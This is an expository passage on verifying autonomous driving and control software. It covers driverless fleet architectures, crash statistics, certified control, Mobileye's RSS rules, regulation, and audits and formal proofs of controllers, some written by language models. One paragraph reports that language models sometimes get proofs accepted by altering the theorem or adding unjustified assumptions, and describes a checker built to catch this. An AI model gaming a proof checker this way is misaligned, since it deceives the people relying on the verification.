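Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, trains its system end to end but keeps an explicit description of the scene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three main parts. One combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser distance sensors) to identify objects and their attributes. Another, based on Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A third predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. The parts exchange named objects and a map of the road, along with learned lists of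 numbers that nobody has labelled. Engineers can therefore check whether the system detected a pedestrian, but they can't read everything that influenced its decision.

A separate layer checks a proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer essential and describes it as "AI-based", with techniques that include reinforcement learning. The layer is therefore probably not a short program that a person could read.

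Srikanth Thirumalai, head of Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has tried such systems and runs a large driverless service, so its view is worth taking seriously. It also has a commercial interest in this conclusion, as Axios notes, because a higher standard would favour the company with the longest record.

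Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that Nvidia's driver assistance software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines an end-to-end system with a "parallel classical safety stack", which provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Nvidia also says that its Alpamayo 2 Super model produces a written trace of its reasoning along with each path, to help engineers tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. The trace can be wrong about what caused the action, just as some comments in the Car Racing program were wrong about the code.

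| Company | Driving system | Explicit description of the scene | Separate check on the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | One end-to-end network | Optional outputs beside the action | None described by Elluswamy |
| Wayve | One end-to-end network | None described by Kendall | A "safety expert sub-system", details unknown |
| Waymo | Several networks, trained end to end | Objects, attributes and a road map | Yes, itself AI-based |
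| Nvidia (DRIVE AV) | An end-to-end system beside a classical one | Not specified | Yes, the classical safety stack |

None of the four describes a system in which a short, readable program decides how to drive.

### Evidence from miles driven

A company can count how often its cars crash even if nobody can read the network or prove much about it. Suppose each mile carries an independent chance p of a death. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. After n miles without a death, the company can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. The same rule gave the limit of 1.5 percent for 200 successful tests in the steel mill example.

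In 2024, about 1.2 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, according to the federal road safety agency. To show that a driverless fleet is no worse, a company would need

> 3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven 20 million miles by then. By August 2026 it had driven more than 200 million without a human driver, so the largest fleet is getting close to the required distance. But the estimate assumes no deaths. After one death, whoever was at fault, the upper limit on the death rate over n miles rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the company would need about 395 million miles. Even then, it would have shown only that its cars are no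 worse than the average driver, and that average includes people who drive drunk or exhausted.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company needs far fewer miles to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. In December 2025, after well over 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reported that its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. Waymo made the comparison itself, but the difference is so large that moderate errors in the human benchmark would not reverse the result. This result is stronger evidence about safety on the road than any of the proofs in the previous section, which all concerned simulated machines.

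Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. According to 天天值得买, North American drivers who use Tesla's supervised self-driving software travel 5.1 million miles per major collision, against a US average of 699,000. Because the driver can take over, the figure measures the combined performance of driver and software. In February 2026, Elluswamy described the software as at least twice as safe as people driving Teslas manually, a much smaller claim than the sevenfold difference from the national average. Part of that difference probably comes from the cars, their owners and the roads they use.

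Statistics of this kind apply to the conditions in which the cars drove. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but as of 18 November its cars were still driving on city streets.

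This incident would not appear in a count of injury crashes, however dangerous it might have been for road workers. It also casts doubt on the assumption that every mile is independent. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, whereas one human driver may correctly read a closure that another misread. Failures can therefore come in groups after a long period without any. A layer that checks paths against traffic laws evidently did not keep the cars out.

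The statistical evidence also applies to only one version of the software because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, changing the code invalidates it. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week would need 50 weeks to collect 250 million miles, and its engineers couldn't change the software during that time. In practice they keep improving it, and they use simulators to check that a new version is no worse than the old one. If they can show this, losing the earlier evidence is less of a problem.

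Tesla trained a network to generate the video from all eight cameras in response to the car's actions, so the driving network's decisions affect what it sees next. Engineers can use this simulator to replay an old incident with new software and see whether the car now behaves better. In one replay that Elluswamy showed, the car gave a pedestrian with a dog more room than before, but the simulator had left out a stop sign. Elluswamy considered the sign unimportant in that test, and it may have been, but an automatic check of thousands of replays would need a way to tell which omissions matter.

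Waymo also uses a simulator, and a separate system called the Critic looks for bad driving in simulation and on the road. Waymo says that without a good Critic the driving system would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo explained in 2025 that the driving system, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model. If that model represents a kind of obstacle badly, the simulator might omit it, the driving system might mishandle it and the Critic might overlook it. Elluswamy says that Tesla trains its simulator and its driving network differently so that engineers can verify them independently.

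### A small program that checks a large one

Engineers can add software that prevents dangerous actions instead of waiting for statistics. The idea did not originate with neural networks. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a secondary one based on the 747's simpler control laws. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within limits that engineers already understood.

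In a general version called Simplex, engineers define the set of states from which the simple controller can always recover. The complex controller operates without restriction inside that set, and the simple one takes over at the boundary. Only the simple controller and the switch have to be correct for the aircraft or car to stay safe, provided both receive correct information about its state.

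A car's safety checker has to know where the obstacles are, and finding them is harder than deciding to brake. Jackson and colleagues argue that an ordinary checker can't be simple enough to verify while also avoiding unnecessary interventions and preventing most collisions. They give the example of lidar in snow, where some laser beams bounce off snowflakes close to the car. If the checker brakes when 10 percent of the readings are close, it will stop the car on an empty road in a snowstorm. If it waits for 90 percent, it will miss a motorcycle. Software that can distinguish snowflakes from motorcycles would solve the problem but might be too complex to verify.

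Certified control makes the complex controller provide evidence that its action is safe. The controller sends the safety checker a certificate containing the proposed action, a selection of sensor readings and, if necessary, an interpretation such as "no obstacle within 40 metres". The sensor signs each reading cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to send but can't forge or alter them. The checker then decides whether the evidence is enough. This works because checking evidence is often much easier than finding it.

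With lidar, each reading shows that a straight line from the car to the point of reflection was clear. A simplified checker for a path 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres high could divide this area into 300 squares of 10 by 10 centimetres and apply the following rule:

> allow "continue at speed v" only if every square contains a signed reading from farther away than v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second, with brakes that can deliver a deceleration of a = 8 metres per second squared, every reading must come from more than 25 metres away. A real rule would need to add a margin for reaction time. In snow, the controller leaves out the readings from snowflakes and submits those from beams that passed between the flakes. It can't do the same with a motorcycle, because the motorcycle blocks every beam through some squares of the path, and those squares would have no valid reading. The checker therefore doesn't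 need to recognise snow or motorcycles.

Jackson and colleagues built a version of this for a race car and formally verified it. The checker's small size matters because proofs of software take a lot of work. They cite seL4, a verified operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose proof took 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years.

The checker still relies on the lidar, the brakes and the assumptions in its rule. It would miss an obstacle that fits between the readings, and it would use the wrong stopping distance on ice. It also needs a safe alternative when it rejects an action, and braking suddenly on a busy motorway may not be safe. An empty road closed for construction could pass the lidar test, because the test checks whether the path is clear and not whether the car is allowed to use it. The certificate also works only on cars with lidar, which Tesla's cars do not have. Jackson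 and colleagues describe a camera version for following lanes but had not formally verified it.

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver assistance systems, instead writes down what counts as safe driving. Its rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), come from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua. The best known sets the minimum distance to the car ahead:

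> d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)²/(2b) − w²/(2B), or 0 if this is negative

Here v is the speed of the following car and w is the speed of the car ahead. The formula assumes the worst case within stated limits, in which the car ahead suddenly brakes with its greatest possible deceleration, B. The following car keeps accelerating at a during the reaction time t, then brakes with a deceleration of at least b. The first three terms add up to the distance the following car travels before it stops, and the last term is the distance the car ahead travels.

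If both cars are moving at 20 metres per second, with t = 0.5, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8, the minimum distance is

> 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres

If the following car's guaranteed braking is only b = 4, perhaps because the road is wet, the distance rises to 40.4 metres. The formula includes the reaction time that the earlier braking specification omitted. An engineer can read the formula, dispute its assumptions and prove that a checker applies it correctly.

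Mobileye says that a car following the RSS rules will never cause an accident. The guarantee covers only accidents the car would be responsible for, so another driver can still hit it. It also covers only the car's decisions, not its perception. RSS needs the distance and speed of the car ahead, so if perception misses that car, the checker can't apply its formula. Jackson and colleagues therefore expect RSS to intervene at the right times but doubt that anyone can verify it together with the perception it depends on.

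Mobileye treats perception as a separate problem and relies on two redundant systems, one using only cameras and the other using lidar and radar. If each missed one critical object in 10,000 and their errors were independent, both would miss the same object once in 100 million. But heavy rain or an oddly shaped trailer could affect both systems at once, and they would then miss the same object more often.

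Certified control and RSS both move the readable code from the controller to the checker. The network chooses how to drive, and a short program allows or blocks its choices. This keeps most of the performance that advocates of end-to-end learning want, because the network can use details, such as a chicken's legs, that the checker needs no variable for. But the proof covers only the dangers that someone wrote into the checker. If the network waits too long at a junction or mispredicts whether a chicken will cross, the mistake is as hard to explain as it would be without the checker.

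### What regulators accept

Mobileye wants regulators to define what counts as a failure and then set an acceptable average distance between failures, starting from its estimate of about 500,000 miles for human drivers. Regulators rely more on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in particular conditions. A safety case can include test results, mileage, simulations and proofs.

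Some rules also contain specifications that a programmer could copy directly. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision by the driver. When another vehicle cuts in visibly, the car must avoid a collision if impact is more than v/12 + 0.35 seconds away, where v is the difference in speed between the two vehicles in metres per second. At a difference of 10 metres per second, this is about 1.2 seconds. Manufacturers submit documents for an audit and the authorities test the car, but manufacturers don't have to prove that their software meets the rule for every value of v.

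In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on the text of a broader regulation for automated driving. It requires a safety case and an audited safety management system from the manufacturer, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use. The monitoring partly addresses the objection that evidence no longer applies when the software changes. Independent assessors already do some of this work. According to Kani, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland assessed Nvidia's DRIVE AV against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems.

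For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed more detailed specifications in November 2025. Since a trained network has no line-by-line requirements to check, the guidance focuses on how developers produce it. They must define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, test the network on data not used for training, and estimate how well the results will carry over to new inputs. They can use formal methods to show that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output, and they can add monitors or backup systems to limit the remaining risk.

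Neither the UN text nor EASA's guidance requires a manufacturer to write the decision as code. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only systems that assist a human crew or work alongside one, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

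## What has been proved about code policies, and what the proofs missed

Mobileye's distance rule is easy to prove things about because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic on a few numbers. Many code policies are like this, and tools can prove a good deal about them in seconds. But writing a policy as a program does not by itself make it provable.

An SMT solver treats a program without loops as a list of cases, one for each route through its conditions. Suppose a controller decides separately whether to brake and whether to steer:

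> if d < 20: brake = 1, otherwise brake = 0
>
> if m > 24: steer = 0.3, otherwise steer = 0

This program has four routes, and each computes the outputs from the inputs by plain arithmetic. If the cases contain only sums, fixed multiples and comparisons of real numbers, the solver always reaches an answer, given enough time. In principle it also does so when the program multiplies inputs together, as in v², although the time can grow very steeply. Every further independent condition can double the number of routes. A decision tree avoids the doubling because each route ends at its own leaf, so a tree with 769 nodes has only 385 routes.

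A solver can treat a loop that runs a fixed number of times as the same lines written out that many times. If loops can run without a limit, no tool can check every controller, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a controller applies the brake, runs some other program P, and then releases the brake. It breaks the rule "never release the brake" exactly if P stops, so a tool that could check this rule for every controller could also decide whether any program stops.

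For a particular loop, a proof is often still possible. It requires an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. Finding invariants used to take an expert, but language models now do much of this work. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote programs, invariants and proofs for more than thirty published algorithms in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker.

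A ReLU network also has no loops, and it only adds, multiplies by constants and compares values with zero, so it is the kind of program that a solver can always decide, given enough time. The difficulty is its size. Written as code, the 512-unit layer of the Car Racing network alone would contain 512 conditions.

Small networks don't have this problem. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small policy networks directly from a description of the task. The verification tool Storm computed the probability that each policy met its requirement, instead of estimating it from trial runs. In all 18 runs, on three simulated tasks, the network achieved the highest probability possible for any policy.

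### Trees that imitate a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, chose decision trees because trees can represent complicated policies and are still easy to verify. Trees are hard to train by trial and error, so the paper's method, VIPER, first trains a network and then trains a tree to imitate it. As in Verma and colleagues' racing experiments, the network supplies a target action for every situation its imitator gets into. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER repeated this for 80 rounds of 10 games each.

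A small tree can't copy the network everywhere, so it matters which states it gets wrong. Bastani and colleagues give an example that is essentially a corridor, with a large reward behind a door near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The ideal policy walks left and goes through the door. A policy that always walks left agrees with it at every square except the one with the door, but gets no reward. Always walking right gets nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the ideal policy at almost every square. An algorithm that counts disagreements would choose the policy that always walks left.

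VIPER therefore gives each situation s a weight:

> weight(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Here V(s) is the total reward from s onwards if the network chooses every action. Q(s, a) is the total if the policy takes action a in s and the network chooses every action after that. Suppose 200 steps of Pong remain, each worth one point, and the ball is about to pass the paddle. The right move earns 200 points and the wrong one earns none, so the weight is 200. When the ball is flying away from the paddle, the network can correct a wrong move later, so the weight is close to 0. VIPER picks training examples with probability proportional to their weight, so the tree uses its few nodes for situations where a mistake loses a lot of reward. The tree needed 769 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, while one trained without the weights needed 7,967.

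Bastani and colleagues then proved four properties, each for a different tree:

| Task | Inputs | Nodes | Property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 7 | 769 | Small changes in the inputs don't change the action, at five sampled states | Under 3 seconds per state |
| Simplified Pong | 5 | 31 | The ball never gets past the paddle | Under 5 seconds |
| Pole on a cart, moving right | 4 | 3 | The pole stays nearly upright for ten steps | 1.5 seconds |
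| Pole on a cart, staying in place | 4 | 3 | The cart and pole settle at the target | 3.9 seconds |

The property proved for Atari Pong is the weakest, because an action can be stable under small changes and still be wrong. The researchers could not prove that the tree never loses because they had no equations for how the game moves the ball. For comparison, they trained a network on the same seven numbers and checked the same five states with Reluplex, an early network verifier. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Network verifiers have become much faster since 2018, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

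The simplified version of Pong replaces the opponent with a wall, and its equations are known. Z3 checked a formula that combined the tree with the motion of the ball and paddle. The goal was to prove that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. Each return puts the ball back in the top half, where the same result applies again, so the proof covers a game of any length.

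Z3 found a counterexample instead. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The tree had played perfectly in tests. The network it imitated did not fail from this starting position, so the imitation had introduced the fault, although Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had other faults. They used the counterexample to find the region where the tree chose a bad action. Either adding one node at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem, and Z3 proved for each repair that the ball never gets past the paddle.

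The proofs for the pole on a cart are narrower. The first covers ten steps of a 200-step run and uses a linear approximation of how the cart moves. The second property, that the cart and pole settle at the target, was false for both the original tree and the network it was trained to imitate. Both had perfect scores, but the score only required the pole not to fall, so the pole could keep swaying. The researchers had to train a new tree to imitate a standard engineering controller. Their proof for that tree also uses an approximation of the motion, and it covers only states in which each of the four inputs is within 0.03 of its target.

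In the Pong and cart experiments, trying to prove a property revealed a weakness in a policy that had a perfect score. The proof attempts found these weaknesses because Bastani and colleagues had thought of the right properties to check. Siboni and colleagues' steel mill is an example of what can happen when nobody thinks of the right property.

### An audit of 174 steel mill controllers

In hot rolling, a heated steel slab passes between rollers several times, up to 25 in the simulator Siboni and colleagues used. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much to thin the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. It receives ten numbers: the current and target values of thickness, grain size and temperature, plus the force, the torque, the mill's limit per pass and the number of passes so far. Grain size is the size of the crystals in the steel, which affects its strength. The controller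 also receives a mask, a list of the actions allowed at that moment.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the controllers in Python, ran them in the simulator and revised them in the light of the results. The best one scored 55.5 on the eight scenarios used in the search, compared with 41.0 for a simple controller written by hand. Siboni and colleagues then audited 174 controllers, including the best one, in five layers:

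1. Twenty-nine checks of the program's text look for problems such as file access, missing return values and divisions that could be by zero.
2. Interval arithmetic, the method that gives loose bounds for networks, estimates whether the outputs stay in range.
3. A catalogue of 11 specifications defines how a controller should behave.
4. Z3 tries to prove these specifications for every input within stated ranges.
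5. Tests on 200 random inputs and seven hand-picked ones cover whatever Z3 could not handle.

The whole audit takes a median of 0.05 seconds per controller. The table gives results for ten of the specifications. The remaining one requires a controller to give the same output whenever it receives the same input.

| Specification | Proved | Refuted | Left to tests | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
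| Never rolls below the target thickness | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never exceeds the mill's limit per pass | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never requests a negative reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes more off a thicker slab | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Waits longer when the grain is finer | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Rolls more slowly when the force is higher | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| Reduction depends on thickness | 0 | 0 | 174 | 0 |
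| Waiting time depends on temperature or grain | 0 | 0 | 174 | 26 |
| Speed depends on force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |
| Output doesn't jump after a tiny change in input | 0 | 0 | 174 | 2 |

To check a rule such as "roll more slowly when the force is higher", the audit tool gives Z3 two copies of the controller. All their inputs are equal except the force, and Z3 looks for values at which the copy with the higher force rolls faster. This works only if the tool can translate the controller into formulas. Most of the controllers search through the mask or call helper functions, which the translator can't handle, so most specifications were checked only by tests.

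The three safety specifications have a perfect record because of how the mask works. It allows a reduction r only if

> r ≤ the smallest of: the mill's limit, 0.7 × thickness, and thickness − target

Any reduction on this list respects the mill's limit and leaves the slab at least as thick as the target. Z3's proofs rest on this fact, so they would hold for any controller that chooses from the mask, including a neural network. The simulator also enforces the mask before every pass. The mask is in effect a safety checker, and the proofs reveal little about the reasoning Gemini wrote. One of the 174 controllers scored only 12.6 but has the same three guarantees as the best one.

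The tests revealed more about the controllers themselves. More than half never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature on any test input. But, as described earlier, the tests missed that the best controller takes less off a 7.05 mm slab than off a 7.00 mm one.

### A safe controller that stops working

Siboni and colleagues also ran the controllers on 42 jobs outside the range used in the search. The best controller failed to finish five, while the simple hand-written one failed to finish two. In one failure, the controller had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm but stopped making progress at 5.400015 mm.

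At that point 3.400015 mm remained. The mask works in steps of 0.1 mm, so the largest reduction it allowed was 3.4 mm. The controller has a rule for finishing a job:

> if 0 < remaining ≤ largest allowed reduction: take off everything that remains

Since 3.400015 is more than 3.4, the rule did not apply. The controller used its general rule instead, which reduces the thickness of fine-grained steel by about 9.5 percent, and requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab did not change. The controller then received almost the same numbers and kept making the same request until no passes were left.

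The missed branch comes from inconsistent rounding. The mask rounds down to a tenth of a millimetre but the remaining thickness is not rounded, so the finishing rule applies only when the remaining thickness is an exact number of tenths. Siboni and colleagues attribute the missed branch to a floating-point margin, a tiny discrepancy in the computer's decimal arithmetic, but the mistake is broader than that. Someone reading only the controller would probably not notice it, because the rounding happens in the code that builds the mask.

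The stalled controller never overshoots, so it satisfies every safety specification in the catalogue. So would a controller that never rolled anything. The catalogue contained no specification that required progress. Siboni and colleagues give one that would have caught the stall:

> if remaining ≥ 1 mm and a 1 mm reduction is allowed: reduction ≥ 1 mm

The audit covered only targets of 5 to 15 mm, which excluded the job with the 2 mm target. But the same mistake also occurs within that range. With a target of 5 mm and a slab of 7.05 mm, the controller requests 0.7 mm, which violates the new specification.

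Adding the line to the catalogue might still not have exposed the fault. The existing tests would probably have missed it, because it occurs only in thin slabs with unusually fine grain. Judging by the published code and input ranges, 200 random inputs have only about a 3 percent chance of including such a slab. Siboni and colleagues expect Z3 to be able to check the specification with the simplified mask from their safety proofs, but this may be optimistic. The mask allows only safe actions, and some of these, such as a 0.5 mm pass, don't make progress. A proof would therefore have to account for how the controller chooses among the allowed actions, which the translator can't yet do.

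The specification also doesn't guarantee that a job will be finished. A controller that took off exactly 1 mm per pass would satisfy it, but would need 105 passes to roll a slab from 110 mm to 5 mm, and the simulator allows only 25. An engineer who wants that guarantee has to add it to the specification, and proving it would require a model of what each pass does to the slab.

Proofs also depend on assumptions about how the program runs. Z3's results apply only when a controller returns an answer. In five simulated runs, controllers crashed because they looked up an entry beyond the end of a list. The mill's limit in those runs was 60 mm, outside the range of 20 to 50 mm that the audit had searched.

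### Proofs of the wrong thing

The audit tool itself had made false proofs before Siboni and colleagues corrected it. Before the correction, it reported that 63 controllers, including the best one, always take more off a thicker slab, or at least no less. A simplified example shows how this happened:

> reduction = 0
>
> reduction = choose_from_mask(wanted)

The translator could handle the first line but not the second. It kept the old value of 0 instead of recording that the value was now unknown. Z3 then correctly proved that 0 is never less than 0. The same fault produced equally meaningless counterexamples for 45 other controllers. After the correction, the tool could neither prove nor refute this specification for any of the 174 controllers.

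The specification about waiting times had a different fault. The tool compared a fixed formula with itself without checking the controller, so it "proved" the property for all 174 controllers. The corrected version proves it for 98. Other defects caused false alarms. The tests used masks that differed slightly from the simulator's, which made 22 controllers appear to break safety or output limits.

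Siboni and colleagues found these mistakes because they ran the tool on many controllers. An engineer who had audited only the best controller would have received a clean report containing a false proof. The translator now discards any value it can't track, which produces fewer but more trustworthy proofs.

Solvers can also be wrong, and as with network verifiers, a false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports false proofs from several solvers, including Z3. In one case, Z3 was given three conditions on a set B: it contains only numbers from 0 to 3, it contains 0, and its union with itself has four members. Z3 reported that no such set exists, although {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies all three conditions. This fault concerns finite sets and would not affect the steel mill proofs, which use ordinary arithmetic.

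The remedy is to have the solver output a certificate, which lists the steps behind its answer in a form that a much simpler program can check. Philipp had AI agents extend Z3 to produce these certificates, write the checkers, and prove the checkers correct. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 of Z3's answers in a set of software proofs. Producing and checking the certificates took about as long as the original verification.

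A valid certificate doesn't show that the problem was translated correctly. Philipp found that a solver called Sundance ignored commands to withdraw an assumption, so it produced a valid proof of a different problem from the one it had received. Philipp writes that "a proof certifies the solver's reading of the input." The steel mill audit had the same weakness one step earlier, in the translation from Python to formulas.

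It is possible to prove a translator correct, and this too is becoming easier. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code wrote such a proof for part of CertiCoq, which translates programs into C. The researchers gave high-level guidance and reviewed the result but wrote none of the proof. Someone could do the same for a translator from Python to Z3. A person would still have to decide whether the specification matches what the engineers meant, because no tool can check that.

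### Language models that write control proofs

Z3 can check a single decision of a short program with almost no help. Proofs about the closed loop usually need an idea that experts have had to find, such as a set of safe states that the machine never leaves. In 2026, several groups had language models look for these ideas and used a separate program to check the results.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, ask a language model for a control formula and a certificate function, which defines the safe set. One of their examples is a system with two state variables, x₁ and x₂. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). The model proposed this policy, with two control inputs:

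> u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²)

It also proposed the function W = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin. To prove safety, the tools have to show that the controls stay within their limits, that every starting point is inside the circle, that every dangerous point is outside it, and that at every point on the circle the motion leads back inside. Together, these conditions mean that the system can never leave the circle.

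Two SMT solvers proved everything except the statement about the motion, which contains the cosine of x₁. Z3 does not support cosine, and the only solver that could accept the statement timed out. The framework then passed the statement to a language model working with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The model's first two attempts failed because of technical errors, and Lean accepted the third.

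The argument is short enough to follow by hand. On the circle, the rate at which W increases is

> 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + q·x₁x₂ + 0.4·(1 + cos x₁)·x₂², where q = −1.4 + 0.2·x₁²

The two fractions add up to at least x₁² + x₂², which is 1 on the circle. The term with q is at least −0.7, because x₁x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and q lies between −1.4 and −1.2. A cosine is at least −1, so the last term is never negative, and the proof doesn't need the cosine's exact value. W therefore increases at a rate of at least 0.3, which means the state is moving inwards.

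The method verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems, including 22 whose proofs SMT solvers alone could not complete. Some of the problems concern stability rather than safety, and many involve no controller, so this is not a success rate for control programs.

*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) covers models with more complicated physics, including a train with air brakes and a cooling system for a nuclear power plant, which had taken a human expert three days to verify. GPT-5 wrote proofs for KeYmaera X, a proof checker for machines that combine software decisions with continuous motion. KeYmaera X's own automation solved none of the five problems. GPT-5 solved two when it saw a full record of its failed attempts, and all five when it summarised what had gone wrong before trying again.

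In one of the problems, a forest department has to keep predator and prey populations above minimum levels, but it can add animals only at unpredictable intervals. The proof uses the fact that neither population changes at one particular combination of the two. If the department restores that combination whenever it can, the length of the next interval doesn't matter. A solver would be unlikely to reach this insight by splitting cases. The five proofs concern models of machines and populations, so they would apply to a real train only if its software and brakes behaved as the model assumes.

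Some of the new proofs also cover the kind of property that the steel mill audit lacked. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol write programs that produce plans, together with Lean proofs that every plan can be carried out and reaches its goal. In one task, a man walks along a one-way path, picking up spanners to tighten nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once. In the program's plans, he picks up every spanner on the way. The proof covers paths of any length and any number of nuts, provided there are at least as many spanners as nuts. The model produced a program and a valid proof in 12 of 13 such tasks.

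Language models sometimes get a proof accepted by changing the theorem's statement or adding an unjustified assumption, so Stein and colleagues' system checks that the theorem is still worded exactly as required and that the proof uses only Lean's standard assumptions. It also rebuilds the whole proof from scratch at the end. But people still have to write down which starting situations count as valid, and a mistake there would lead to a correct proof about the wrong set of tasks.

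*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) aims to verify part of Autoware, an open-source driving system. It uses KeYmaera X to prove safety and progress for a model of a vehicle. The safety proof shows that the vehicle stays within its safe conditions, and the progress proof shows that some control strategy brings it to its target. The actual controller may not follow such a strategy, so the project also monitors the controller while it runs.

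### Proofs that begin with named numbers

Nearly all of these policies receive a few quantities with known meanings. The system with the cosine has two state variables, simplified Pong has five, and the steel mill controllers receive ten numbers and a mask. Stein and colleagues' planning programs receive lists of facts such as "spanner 1 is at location 2". None of the proofs deals with camera images as input.

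The Atari Pong tree comes closest. The network it imitated played from images, but the tree itself received positions and velocities that Bastani and colleagues had extracted from the screen. They consider this restriction reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most proofs need a model of how the machine moves, and engineers write such models in terms of positions and speeds. Software can locate the ball in Pong almost without error, because it is always a bright block on a plain background. But on a road, an estimate of an obstacle's position can be wrong by metres, and a solver that receives only the tree cannot account for that error.

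## What a proof about the code is worth when perception is a black box

Hu and colleagues claimed that decision logic written as code stays fully verifiable even when a black-box network supplies its inputs. Whether they are right depends on what an engineer wants to prove.

Some properties concern only the controller's output, such as "never brake and accelerate at the same time". A solver can prove that a program has this property for every possible input, so it holds even if perception reports a clear road when there is a wall ahead. But such properties give code little advantage over a network. An engineer can guarantee this one for any controller by adding a line that sets the throttle to zero whenever the brake is on.

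Other properties relate the output to the estimate, such as "if the estimated distance is less than 20 metres, brake fully". These also hold however wrong perception is, because they refer to the estimate and not to the obstacle. But the proof must cover every value perception can send. For example, computers represent the result of dividing zero by zero as a special value, "not a number", and evaluate "less than 20" as false for it. A program that receives this value would not brake, and a proof for every distance from 0 to 200 would not reveal the problem.

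Properties of the world, such as "the car never hits a stationary obstacle", also depend on how the car moves and how wrong perception can be. We can't find a limit on perception's error by analysing the code.

The wording of a property can obscure whether it describes the code or the physical world. Siboni and colleagues' proof that a controller "never rolls below the target thickness" sounds like it covers the steel itself, but Z3 proved only that the requested reduction never exceeds the reported thickness minus the target. If a gauge reported every slab as 0.3 mm thicker than it is, the controller could roll a slab 0.3 mm too thin without violating the proven property. The simulator always reports the exact thickness, so this error never arose there.

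### A braking rule with a margin

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. Its brakes deliver 6 metres per second squared, and its program decides ten times a second, so the car may travel for another 0.1 seconds before it can react. To stop in time, it needs

> 20 × 0.1 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 2 + 33.3 = 35.3 metres

If perception can overestimate the distance by up to 3 metres, the program has to add those 3 metres as a margin:

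> if estimated distance < 38.3, then brake = 1

The proof is short. If the program doesn't brake, the estimate is at least 38.3 metres, so the true distance is at least 35.3 metres. The car can then wait for the next decision and still stop in time. The same reasoning applies at every decision until the car brakes, so it never hits the obstacle.

Suppose perception overestimates the distance by 5 metres. When the estimate is 38.3 metres, the obstacle is 33.3 metres away and the program doesn't brake. By the next decision, 31.3 metres remain and the car needs 33.3 to stop. It hits the obstacle at √(2 × 6 × 2) ≈ 4.9 metres per second, about 18 kilometres per hour. The program followed its rule exactly, and the proof of the rule is still valid.

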